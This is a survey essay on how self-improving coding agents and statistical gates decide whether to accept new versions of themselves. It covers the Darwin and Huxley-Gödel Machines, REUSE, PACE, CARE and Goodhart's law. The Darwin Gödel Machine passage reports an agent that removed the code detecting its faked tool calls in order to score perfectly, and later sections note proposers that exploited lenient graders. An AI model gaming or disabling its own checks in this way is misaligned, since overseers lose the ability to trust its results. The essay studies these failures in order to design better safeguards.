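The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. The score affects only how often a version becomes a parent. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents, and a rule requiring each version to outscore its parent would have rejected both.

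After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the best score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the gain on the search tasks did not carry over.

#### Coding skill as a stand-in

The design assumes that a version with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, since changing its own code is a programming task. Zhang and colleagues found indirect support for this in a comparison run where the original agent made every modification and progress soon tapered off. Later versions therefore seem to have been better at making modifications than the original. But this doesn't show that, of two similar versions, the one with the higher coding score is the better modifier.

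A second experiment had a different target, a fault in which the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result without running anything. To detect this, the researchers' code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. After two modifications, one version got a perfect score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 2 by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it.

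A candidate that edits its own code can disable any part of the test that depends on that code. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. A gate that went by the score would have chosen the version that cheated over another that scored 1.67 without cheating.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

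Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption about coding scores directly. They call a version's potential to lead to better versions its *metaproductivity*. A *clade*, a term from biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. If the system picks the final agent by its true performance, the *clade metaproductivity* of version $a$ is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

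Here $C(a)$ is the clade of $a$ when the search ends, and $U(a')$ is the share of coding tasks that version $a'$ can solve. The value is the expected score of the best agent in that branch of the family tree. It depends on how the search works and how much time remains. A version whose descendants score well only after ten generations has little value if there is time for only two.

Wang and colleagues prove that knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs costs nothing. Nobody knows the true value, so their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimates it by pooling all the test results in a clade:

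$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}$$

Suppose version P passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 10 of 40. Version Q passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 26 of 40. P scores higher on its own, with 60 per cent against Q's 40. But P's clade (P and its children) passes only 22 of 60 tests, or 37 per cent, while Q's passes 34 of 60, or 57 per cent. The system would therefore usually choose Q as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so that branches with few results can still be chosen.

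The Huxley-Gödel Machine also treats creating a version and testing one as separate decisions. It adds a version when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests it can have about 55 versions, compared with only 13 if every version had to take 60 tests. Promising versions get more tests, which moves the pooled average closer to the score of the clade's best member.

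#### How well a version's own score predicts

Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing each version's estimated promise with the best score among its descendants in the finished family trees. They did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and their own system. The table shows the correlations, which give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

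| System | Basis of the estimate | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The version's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The version's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Results from its clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A version's own score accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in how good its best descendant was, which is poor support for using a coding score to identify the best builder of successors. The relationship may look weak partly because the scores are noisy, and each row describes a different family tree. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's advantage over SICA shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.512 against 0.444, but grows on Polyglot.

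The better estimate comes too late for most checks on whether to accept a new version. Wang and colleagues left out the version's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant, so the prediction came only from the other branches and didn't rely on the answer it was meant to predict. A new candidate has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and the estimate is just its own score. The method can still help a system decide which of its older versions to develop further.

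Starting from 40 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent, a modest difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a larger advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231.

### Whether the coding gains are general

Both systems end the regress with a coding benchmark, so their results depend on whether a higher score on it means better coding in general. The early evidence was encouraging. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2. The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only slightly above the original's 20.

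A later comparison is less favourable. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran both systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks. They also ran their own system, ELITE, which uses no task scores to choose between versions. In each round, ELITE makes seven modifications of the same parent, compares their code, and combines the compatible parts into one new version. ELITE accepts this version if it runs and passes basic checks. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

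| System | SWE-bench Pro (used in the search) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 28.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ELITE | 25.6 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

The two systems that selected by score gained almost nothing outside the benchmark they had used. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, both gained 6 points on SWE-benchVerified, so their gains can transfer. ELITE still did better on both outside benchmarks, but the samples were small and the other two systems had only one run each with that model.

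ELITE did not improve on SWE-bench Pro without its basic checks, finishing at 59.4 per cent after starting at 60. In one round that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, six of the seven modified agents scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, and the seventh scored 3.3. When most proposals are good and a few are disastrous, choosing between them is largely a matter of rejecting the broken ones. The checks didn't ensure steady progress, though, and in that run two of the five accepted versions scored lower than their predecessors.

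### Measuring the improver separately

The link between skill at a task and skill at self-modification is weaker still when the task isn't coding. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*, an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at changing its own code. In their system, a *task agent* does the work, and a *meta agent* modifies both the task agent and itself. The two agents form one program, called a hyperagent.

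This separation makes it possible to measure skill at improvement directly. The meta agent stays fixed and gets $k$ attempts to produce better task agents, starting from task agent $A$. Its score is

$$\mathrm{imp@}k = S(A^*_k) - S(A)$$

where $A^*_k$ is the best agent it produced, chosen on separate validation tasks, and $S$ is the score on held-out tasks. The measure avoids the regress because the meta agent builds task agents, which don't have to build anything themselves.

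Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents improve at two tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved parts of these hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and allowed 50 attempts. The scores are medians of five runs.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95 per cent confidence interval |
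|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had not been trained on the new job. It had developed general methods, such as recording the scores of earlier versions and noting why some had failed. This is some support for Chalmers's second premise, because skill at improving systems in two fields helped in a third. It also shows that a task score can be misleading, because the transferred hyperagents initially scored zero at grading, the same as the untrained agent, but were far better at producing good graders.

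Some of the gain was probably easy to get, because the original task agent scored zero only for putting its answers in the wrong format, and a meta agent could make progress just by correcting that. Earlier experience also gave hyperagents a head start but not clearly a higher limit. Their advantage faded over a longer run in which the meta agents could keep improving themselves. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

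In these experiments, people still controlled the tests and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, which Chalmers's first premise requires.

### Learning efficiently from experience

Another way to judge a self-improving system is by how much it gains from a given amount of experience. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, measured this with models whose weights stayed fixed. Each model played games, studied the results, and saved tools, strategies and notes for its later attempts. The researchers define *plasticity* as

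$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

where $S_0$ and $S_T$ are the scores on held-out games before and after learning, and $C_T$ is the cost of the practice and study in between. The definition resembles Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, with dollars as the measure of experience.

The main results use a variant that stops counting once a model has made 90 per cent of its estimated total gain, so that a model is not penalized for continuing after it has stopped improving. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per 1,000 dollars and Claude Opus 5 gained 233. Claude Fable 5 gained only 57 but ended with the highest scores. In the harder chess test, it rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from almost zero to 36.9 per cent.

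A gate that used plasticity would therefore choose GPT-5.6 Sol, and one that used the final score would choose Claude Fable 5. Plasticity can favour a small, cheap gain over a large one. A version that gains 20 points for 50 dollars scores 400, and one that gains 60 points for 600 dollars scores 100, although the second may be much more useful. The measure also depends on what companies charge, so halving a model's price would double its plasticity without any change in the model.

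The board-game ranking for learning efficiency did not carry over to NetHack, a long adventure game in which the player sees only part of the world. With experience, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while the average for Claude Opus 5.5, which was not in the board-game comparison, rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

Singh and colleagues also examined where learning failed. Models with low plasticity often had a relevant tool or note but didn't use it. The better learners used their tools and notes more, but still made mistakes because the saved material was poor or they applied it badly. Self-modification could also lower performance. Claude Opus 5 improved a great deal at Go, then introduced an error into one of its own tools at the last checkpoint, and its score dropped sharply.

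### How one developer measures AI research ability

The systems above change a small program around a fixed model. An AI system's contribution is harder to judge at a company that trains new models, because many people, experiments and computers also contribute to each one. Anthropic has reported three measures of Claude's contribution, and they seem inconsistent.

| Measure | Reported result | What it describes |
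|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on a training-code task | From about 3 times to about 52 times over successive models | How much faster a piece of training code runs after Claude has rewritten it |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | How much of the work Claude directs, under human supervision |
| Overall acceleration | No sustained doubling attributable to AI | How much faster research advances because of AI |

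These results can all be true, even though the first suggests an enormous improvement and the third a limited one. The first concerns a single, well-defined task where success can be measured by timing the code. Code that runs 52 times faster in a test does not make research 52 times faster, and companies have probably already removed much of the waste from the code they use for real training.

A simple formula shows how little a large gain on one part of the work can add to the whole. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

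$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If rewriting code takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI makes that part 52 times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.11 times faster. To double the overall rate, AI would have to speed up about 51 per cent of the work by the same factor.

The 26 per cent figure is also compatible with research going less than twice as fast. If the work that Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people supervise the work and experiments still wait for computers. Claude may also lead projects that nobody would otherwise have started, which would raise its share without saving any time.

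All three results are self-reported. Anthropic chose the training-code task, defined what counts as leading, and used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. METR's outside estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration does not confirm these results, because it measures the rate of improvement whatever the cause, including extra staff or computing power.

A gate could include the training-code task for every candidate, but the result would be weak evidence of ability in the rest of research. Overall acceleration of research is a much closer measure of the ability that Chalmers described. But measuring it takes months, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period, which makes it hard to tell which version caused the acceleration.

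## Turning test results into a decision

A gate needs a rule for turning test scores into a decision. The most common rule is to accept any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. But a candidate can score higher by luck on a finite set of tasks, and a self-improvement loop creates many chances for this to happen because it tests many candidates.

### Three sources of false promotion

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of false promotion: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting new candidates to earlier results on the same tasks.

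Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates favours those that were lucky on the test. Suppose eight candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and each gets a different result from the incumbent on 10 per cent of 2,000 tasks. Each candidate's measured gain then has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the eight gains are independent, the largest will be about 1 percentage point on average, and at least one will almost certainly be above zero.

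Testing many times has a similar effect, even with one candidate per round. If a test passes 5 per cent of worthless candidates, the chance of at least one false promotion is above one half after 14 such candidates. After 200, there will have been about ten false promotions.

Adaptation is harder to correct for, because the candidates come to depend on the tasks used to judge them. For example, a proposer that knows nothing about the 2,000 yes-or-no questions on a test could submit 101 sheets of random answers and see the score of each. If it then reversed every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 per cent and took a majority vote on each question across all 101 sheets, the resulting sheet would score about 57 per cent on that test but 50 per cent on any other set of questions.

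The usual correction for repeated testing divides the permitted error among the tests. Here it would lower the limit from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the final sheet would still pass easily. A sheet of random answers written without seeing any scores would have less than one chance in a billion of scoring as high. The correction fails because it assumes nobody used the test's results to write the answers.

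### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues propose a gate called REUSE that allows for all three sources of error while using the same hidden tasks in every round:

1. The proposer makes up to $K$ candidates. It can study a separate set of development data as much as it likes, but it never sees the hidden tasks.
2. The gate runs the incumbent and every candidate on the $n$ hidden tasks.
3. For each candidate, it counts the tasks on which only the candidate succeeds (wins) and those on which only the incumbent succeeds (losses). It ignores the rest.
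4. It calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce at least that many wins. With 120 wins and 80 losses, the probability is about 0.3 per cent.
5. If this probability is low enough for at least one candidate, the gate promotes the one with the largest gain. The proposer learns only which candidate passed, or that none did.

The calculation in step 4 is a *paired sign test*. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so a large majority of wins is unlikely.

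The limit on feedback in step 5 deals with adaptation. The hidden tasks can influence the proposer only through the list of earlier decisions, and there are few enough possible lists to count. Suppose there are eight candidates a round and the gate has made two promotions in the first nine rounds. There are 36 ways to choose the two rounds and 64 to choose the two winners, which makes 2,304 possible lists. Given any one of these lists, the hidden tasks have no further influence on the next candidates, so the sign test is valid for them. REUSE therefore makes its test strict enough to cover all 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 comparisons that could have happened in round 10, although it carries out only eight.

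If the proposer saw scores instead, the number of possible histories would be enormous, and a test that allowed for all of them would hardly ever accept anything.

#### The error budget

Let $\alpha$ be the permitted probability of making any false promotion in the whole run. In round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each comparison gets the share

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{C\,t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)}, \qquad C = K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}$$

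$C$ is the number of possible comparisons. The other factors in the denominator divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions so the total never exceeds $\alpha$. REUSE uses half of each share for the sign test and half for a cautious estimate of the size of the gain.

If the two versions disagree on a fraction $d$ of tasks, the smallest true gain that the gate can reliably detect is approximately

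$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d \ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

The table works this out for 2,000 hidden tasks, 10 per cent disagreement and a total error of 5 per cent.

| | Round 1, one candidate | Round 10, two earlier promotions, eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $t(t+1)$ | 2 | 110 |
| $(p+1)(p+2)$ | 2 | 12 |
| Possible comparisons, $C$ | 1 | 18,432 |
| Share of the budget, $\delta_{t,p}$ | 0.0125 | 0.0000000021 |
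| $\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})$ | 5.08 | 20.7 |
| Smallest detectable gain | 2.25 points | 4.55 points |

The formula is an approximation for large samples and slightly overstates the lead needed here. With exactly 200 disagreements, a candidate needs 119 wins to pass the sign test in the first case (a lead of 1.9 points) and 143 in the second (a lead of 4.3 points).

The share of the budget shrinks by a factor of about six million, but the detectable gain only doubles, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Bringing the threshold in round 10 back down to 2.25 points would take about 8,200 hidden tasks instead of 2,000. The rising threshold is still a problem for a long self-improvement loop, because improvements often get smaller as a system gets better.

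Some increase in the threshold seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues describe a proposer that sees only whether each candidate passes, yet can defeat a gate whose threshold rises too slowly. In each round, it combines a small real improvement with a random quirk that has no effect on average. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to raise the score on the hidden tasks. After many promotions, it knows which quirks raise the score and combines them into one candidate that passes with no real gain. The proof applies to a particular class of gates and uses graded scores, so it does not cover every pass-or-fail test.

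### Why fewer false promotions did not mean a larger gain

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting which type of forest covers a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the prediction program. The researchers ran each method 30 times and checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows false promotions out of all promotions, and the average final gain in percentage points.

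| Gate | False, 2,000 tasks | Gain, 2,000 tasks | False, 10,000 tasks | Gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if above the incumbent's | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Paired test, 5 per cent error for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Paired test, 5 per cent error divided among 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

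With 2,000 hidden tasks, the simplest rule's final gain was as large as REUSE's, even though nearly a fifth of its promotions were false. The mistakes were small (the worst lost 0.89 points), and about ten real improvements in every run made up for them. The language model that proposed the changes also stayed fixed, so a false promotion could give it a worse program to start from without making it worse at proposing changes. False promotions could do more damage in a system that rewrites its own proposer.

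REUSE alone also had the advantage of a draft, which the proposer improved on the development data before submitting it to the hidden test. This makes the comparison less direct. In a later set of ten runs, REUSE used the hidden test only about four times in 200 rounds, so several small improvements could build up into one large enough to detect. Its promotions gained 2.2 points each on average, compared with 0.5 under the simplest rule. When Sun and colleagues removed the draft and tested one candidate in every round, the number of promotions with 2,000 hidden tasks fell from 97 to 30. Much of REUSE's large final gain therefore seems to come from the draft.

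The experiment also provides only weak evidence that adaptation is a serious problem in practice. The paired test that divided its error among 1,600 comparisons made no false promotions, even though its proposer saw every score and the test did not correct for adaptation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of heavily used benchmarks often find less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

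REUSE adds a guarantee. Using only the hidden tasks, it could certify an average gain of at least 3.1 points with 2,000 tasks and 5.3 points with 10,000. This may not be very useful if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. It is more useful if the new version will control something important, or if nobody has 50,000 spare examples to check it with afterwards.

### Other statistical gates

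Older methods provide some feedback without revealing every score. Sun and colleagues mention one, the Ladder, which was designed for machine-learning competitions and releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best. Three recent proposals deal specifically with self-improving systems.

#### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each test as a betting game. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the tasks one at a time, skipping those on which the two versions get the same result. On each remaining task, it bets half the stake on the candidate, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most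 1 in 20.

Because the limit holds at every point in the game, the gate can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking after every task and stopping at a favourable moment would raise the error rate. The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can detect. If the gate bets half the stake each time, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63 per cent of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60 per cent will therefore usually fail, however many tasks there are, even though it is a real improvement. Smaller bets would allow the gate to detect it, but more slowly.

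PACE's 5 per cent limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 200 worthless candidates could produce up to ten false promotions on average. ZayxShawn also reuses the same tasks in every round and relies on experiments to show that this does little harm.

In these experiments, small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems while another model edited their instructions. ZayxShawn had added one harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. With the largest model, accepting any higher score led to an average gain of 54 points, but the gain varied widely over five runs. PACE gained 74 points with little variation. With a smaller model, both rules gained 57 points. When there was no large improvement to find, accepting any higher score led to 13 to 21 promotions a run, at least 72 per cent of them false, and lowered the most fragile model's accuracy by 4.9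 points. False promotions can therefore do more harm than they did on Covertype, although five runs are a small sample.

PACE can also miss part of a real gain. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points, while accepting any version that scored higher gained 18.

#### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and limits the error over the whole run, as REUSE does. The $k$th candidate to reach the final test is allotted an error of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, where $\delta$ is the total error allowed. If the total is 5 per cent, the first candidate gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however long the run lasts.

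The final test uses tasks that the gate draws at random after the candidate is complete. Adaptation is then harmless, because the proposer could not have fitted the candidate to that draw. This method needs a steady supply of new test results. In a basic version of the test, about 51,000 tasks are enough to guarantee an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point gain with the first candidate, and about 82,000 with the tenth. A test that accounts for how rarely two similar versions disagree needs far fewer tasks.

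Wu and colleagues compared several rules on a program that calculates areas under curves, whose true score they could compute exactly. In each of a run's 40 rounds, the proposer changed how finely the program divided each curve. A rule that accepted any candidate that scored higher on eight sample tasks made at least one false promotion in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs.

Adopting a trained model is different from adopting the procedure that trained it. Suppose a system trains its current version with a new learning rate to produce a candidate. Testing the candidate shows whether that model is better, but the next model trained the same way might be worse. To adopt the learning rate itself, the system would have to compare many training runs at the old and new rates. This matters for a self-improvement loop because many proposed changes are to the training method.

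#### Protecting what already works

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that learn from their failures. A change that repairs those failures may break something else, so the paper's test for accepting a new version measures both how much it gains on tasks the current version fails and how much its results change on tasks the current version completes.

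Suppose the incumbent fails 40 per cent of all tasks. The gate allows an average change of 5 points on the other 60 per cent, which could lower the overall score by at most 3 points. A candidate that fixes a tenth of the failures raises the overall score by 4 points, so the gate can accept it with a net gain of at least 1 point. In practice, the gate also has to subtract a margin for measurement error.

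This rule stops working when the incumbent is already very good. If the incumbent fails only 4 per cent of tasks, no candidate can gain more than 4 points, but the 5-point allowance on the other 96 per cent could lower the overall score by 4.8 points. The gate would reject even a perfect candidate. Cai and colleagues propose measuring how much each candidate has lost on the tasks the incumbent passes, instead of assuming that it has lost the full 5 points.

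They also suggest how to find out why a loop has stopped improving. The proposer may have run out of good candidates, or it may still be making them while the gate lacks the evidence to accept them. Developers can test a batch of candidates on extra data to estimate how often the proposer makes a real improvement. If real improvements are common, more test tasks will help, and if they are rare, the proposer needs work.

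### Rules for several criteria

A gate with several criteria needs a rule for combining them. The strictest rule rejects a candidate if any score falls, as the idea of domination requires. Measured scores can fall by chance, so a practical version checks whether each fall is larger than chance would plausibly explain. Suppose the gate makes 20 such checks, and each raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless candidates. If the checks are independent, a harmless candidate passes all of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, so the gate rejects about 64 per cent of harmless candidates. It rejects fewer if the checks tend to raise false alarms together.

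The gate can reject fewer harmless candidates by requiring stronger evidence of a loss, but it will then miss more real losses. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent, the gate rejects only about 5 per cent of harmless candidates. However, if each measured change in score has a standard error of 2 points, this stricter standard lowers the chance of catching a real 5-point loss from 80 per cent to 38 per cent. More test tasks would raise both detection rates but cost more to run.

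Majority rule accepts a new version if it beats the current one on most of the tests. This allows a few losses, but it can produce a cycle in which version B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Version 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Version 2 beats version 1 on tests 2 and 3, version 3 beats version 2 on tests 1 and 3, and version 1 beats version 3 on tests 1 and 2. A loop that promotes whichever version wins more tests could make three promotions and end up where it started, even with perfectly accurate scores. A weighted average with fixed weights cannot produce this cycle, because every promotion must raise the same number. Here the equal-weight average is 2 for all three versions, so the gate would keep version 1.

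### CARE

The food-delivery service Keeta provides an example of a gate with several criteria. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how Keeta trained its own customer-service model to replace GPT-5.4. The new model can replace the old one if it meets three conditions under every set of business rules and tools, $c$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \ge Q_{\text{old}}(c) - \delta, \qquad H_{\text{new}}(c) \le H_{\text{old}}(c), \qquad K_{\text{new}} < K_{\text{old}}$$

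$Q$ is the quality of service, $H$ is the rate of serious violations, such as a prohibited action, and $K$ is the cost per conversation. Quality may fall by at most a small amount $\delta$, the violation rate must not rise, and cost must fall. The new model can therefore be an acceptable replacement without being more capable, which suits a company that mainly wants a cheaper service and more control over it.

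Keeta uses a different rule to decide whether to adopt each update to its model. The candidate first handles simulated conversations, which are inspected separately for mistakes. Its combined score must be at least as high as the current version's. It must then do well enough in an online comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve it.

After five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent, compared with 4.60 per cent for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, and the cost of serving an order was 70.5 per cent lower.

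Keeta's model and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal combined scores, 96.07 and 96.10, but their results differed on the separate measures. Keeta's score matches a simple average of its model's accuracy in simulation (94.1) and the share of its conversations without a confirmed failure (98.03). If the same formula applies to GPT-5.4, its simulation accuracy was about 96.8. That would mean Keeta's model was nearly 3 points worse at completing simulated cases and nearly 3 points better at avoiding failures, so a rule against a decline in either measure would have kept GPT-5.4.

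Neither measure is enough by itself. Before the five rounds, Keeta's model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model it started from, but it also had more confirmed failures. Another training method produced a model that immediately passed customers to human staff and completed only 15.1 per cent of simulated cases. That model would probably commit few violations and cost little to run, so only the quality condition would rule it out.

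### Infinity Machine

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. It cannot write to the gate, which checks each candidate as follows:

1. The candidate may change at most 12 files, and only files that the agent is allowed to edit.
2. The score must not fall by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on either the tasks used to develop the change or a set of held-out tasks.
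3. The candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person must review the candidate before it goes into use.

The review in step 4 treats a very large gain as a warning because the candidate may have found a fault in the test, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. This is a reasonable precaution for Ganesan's system, whose proposers exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. The extra review delays real breakthroughs, but it takes little effort.

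The tolerance of 0.03 allows for noise, but the right size depends on the number of tasks. If two equally good versions disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, 0.03 is about four standard deviations of the difference in their scores with 2,000 tasks, but less than half of one with 20. With only 20 tasks, the gate would often reject harmless changes.

These rules also do not require improvement, so small losses can accumulate over many promotions, as they can with SEAL. Wu and colleagues note that researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this kind of decline "bio-creep". The cost limit has the same weakness, because five increases of 50 per cent make the system 7.6 times as expensive. A gate could prevent both problems by also comparing every candidate with a fixed early version.

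Ganesan reports only one attempt to pass this gate, so there is little evidence about how well it works. The agent had written itself a playbook of advice, and the gate rejected the change for costing too much.

In a separate experiment, the system chose its own research problems and wrote the programs that scored its solutions. Other agents then looked for faults in those programs and checked the results independently. In one of the three runs, worse solutions received higher scores, and none of the checks revealed the error. A statistical test would not have revealed it either, because it can only show that a score has risen, not that a higher score means a better solution.

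### Guarantees depend on the choice of tasks

A statistical guarantee applies to a particular *distribution* of tasks, meaning how often each kind of task comes up. For REUSE, this is the distribution that the hidden tasks came from. Wu and colleagues require the designer to declare a distribution before the test, and Cai and colleagues use the tasks that users bring. If the test tasks come from a fixed collection, the guarantee covers only that collection. The separate examples in the Covertype experiment came from the same dataset as the hidden tasks, so the absence of false promotions is not evidence about forests elsewhere.

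Users' needs can also change after the test. Suppose a gate has correctly established a gain of 2 points. The gain can disappear if 2 per cent of the tasks are then replaced by new ones that the old version completes and the new version fails. Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee to changing tasks by subtracting an allowance for the size of the change, but someone has to estimate that size.

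Whoever chooses the mixture of test tasks also chooses how much weight each kind of task gets in the average score. Candidate A, which is much better at mathematics and slightly worse at practical work, beats the incumbent only if more than a fifth of the tasks are mathematical. With enough tasks, any of these gates could correctly accept A on one mixture and reject it on another.

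## How the criterion shapes what the system becomes good at

A self-improvement loop may apply the same criterion to hundreds of candidates, one after another. Over that many rounds, the criterion affects which abilities the system gains, keeps and loses, including abilities that no test measures.

### Abilities the gate does not measure

Suppose the gate for a software-repair system measures only how many faults each version repairs, and every accepted update raises that score by one point. Users also want the system to explain its repairs, which the gate ignores. What happens to the explanations depends on how the two abilities are related:

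- If the same change helps both, such as a better understanding of the code, the explanations improve although nobody tests them.
- If the abilities are unrelated, each update might raise or lower the quality of the explanations by one point with equal probability. After 100 updates, the expected change is zero, but its standard deviation is 10 points. Real changes are more likely to do harm than good, because a random change to something that works usually makes it worse.
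- If the abilities compete for a limited resource, such as the ten minutes the system has for each request, the gate favours versions that spend less time explaining.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that optimising a measure that counts only some attributes of an outcome can push every omitted attribute to its minimum. The result holds when the attributes compete for limited resources, each has a lowest possible level, and optimisation reaches a stable outcome. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could take resources from it and raise the measured score further.

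The damage may appear only after real progress. Suppose the measured score is the minutes the system spends on the repair, while the true score is the square root of those minutes plus the square root of the minutes it spends on the explanation.

| | Repair (minutes) | Explanation (minutes) | Unused (minutes) | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
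| Later version | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Final version | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 |

At first the system uses time it had been wasting, so the measured score and the true score both rise. Once no wasted time is left, it can raise the measured score only by cutting the explanation, which lowers the true score.

Many abilities of language models improve together, so competition on this scale may be unusual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless distinguishes "narrow" gains on AI research benchmarks from "broad" gains on economically valuable tasks, because a system could make narrow gains without broad ones.

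### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now covers several kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and each can occur when a system chooses its own replacement.

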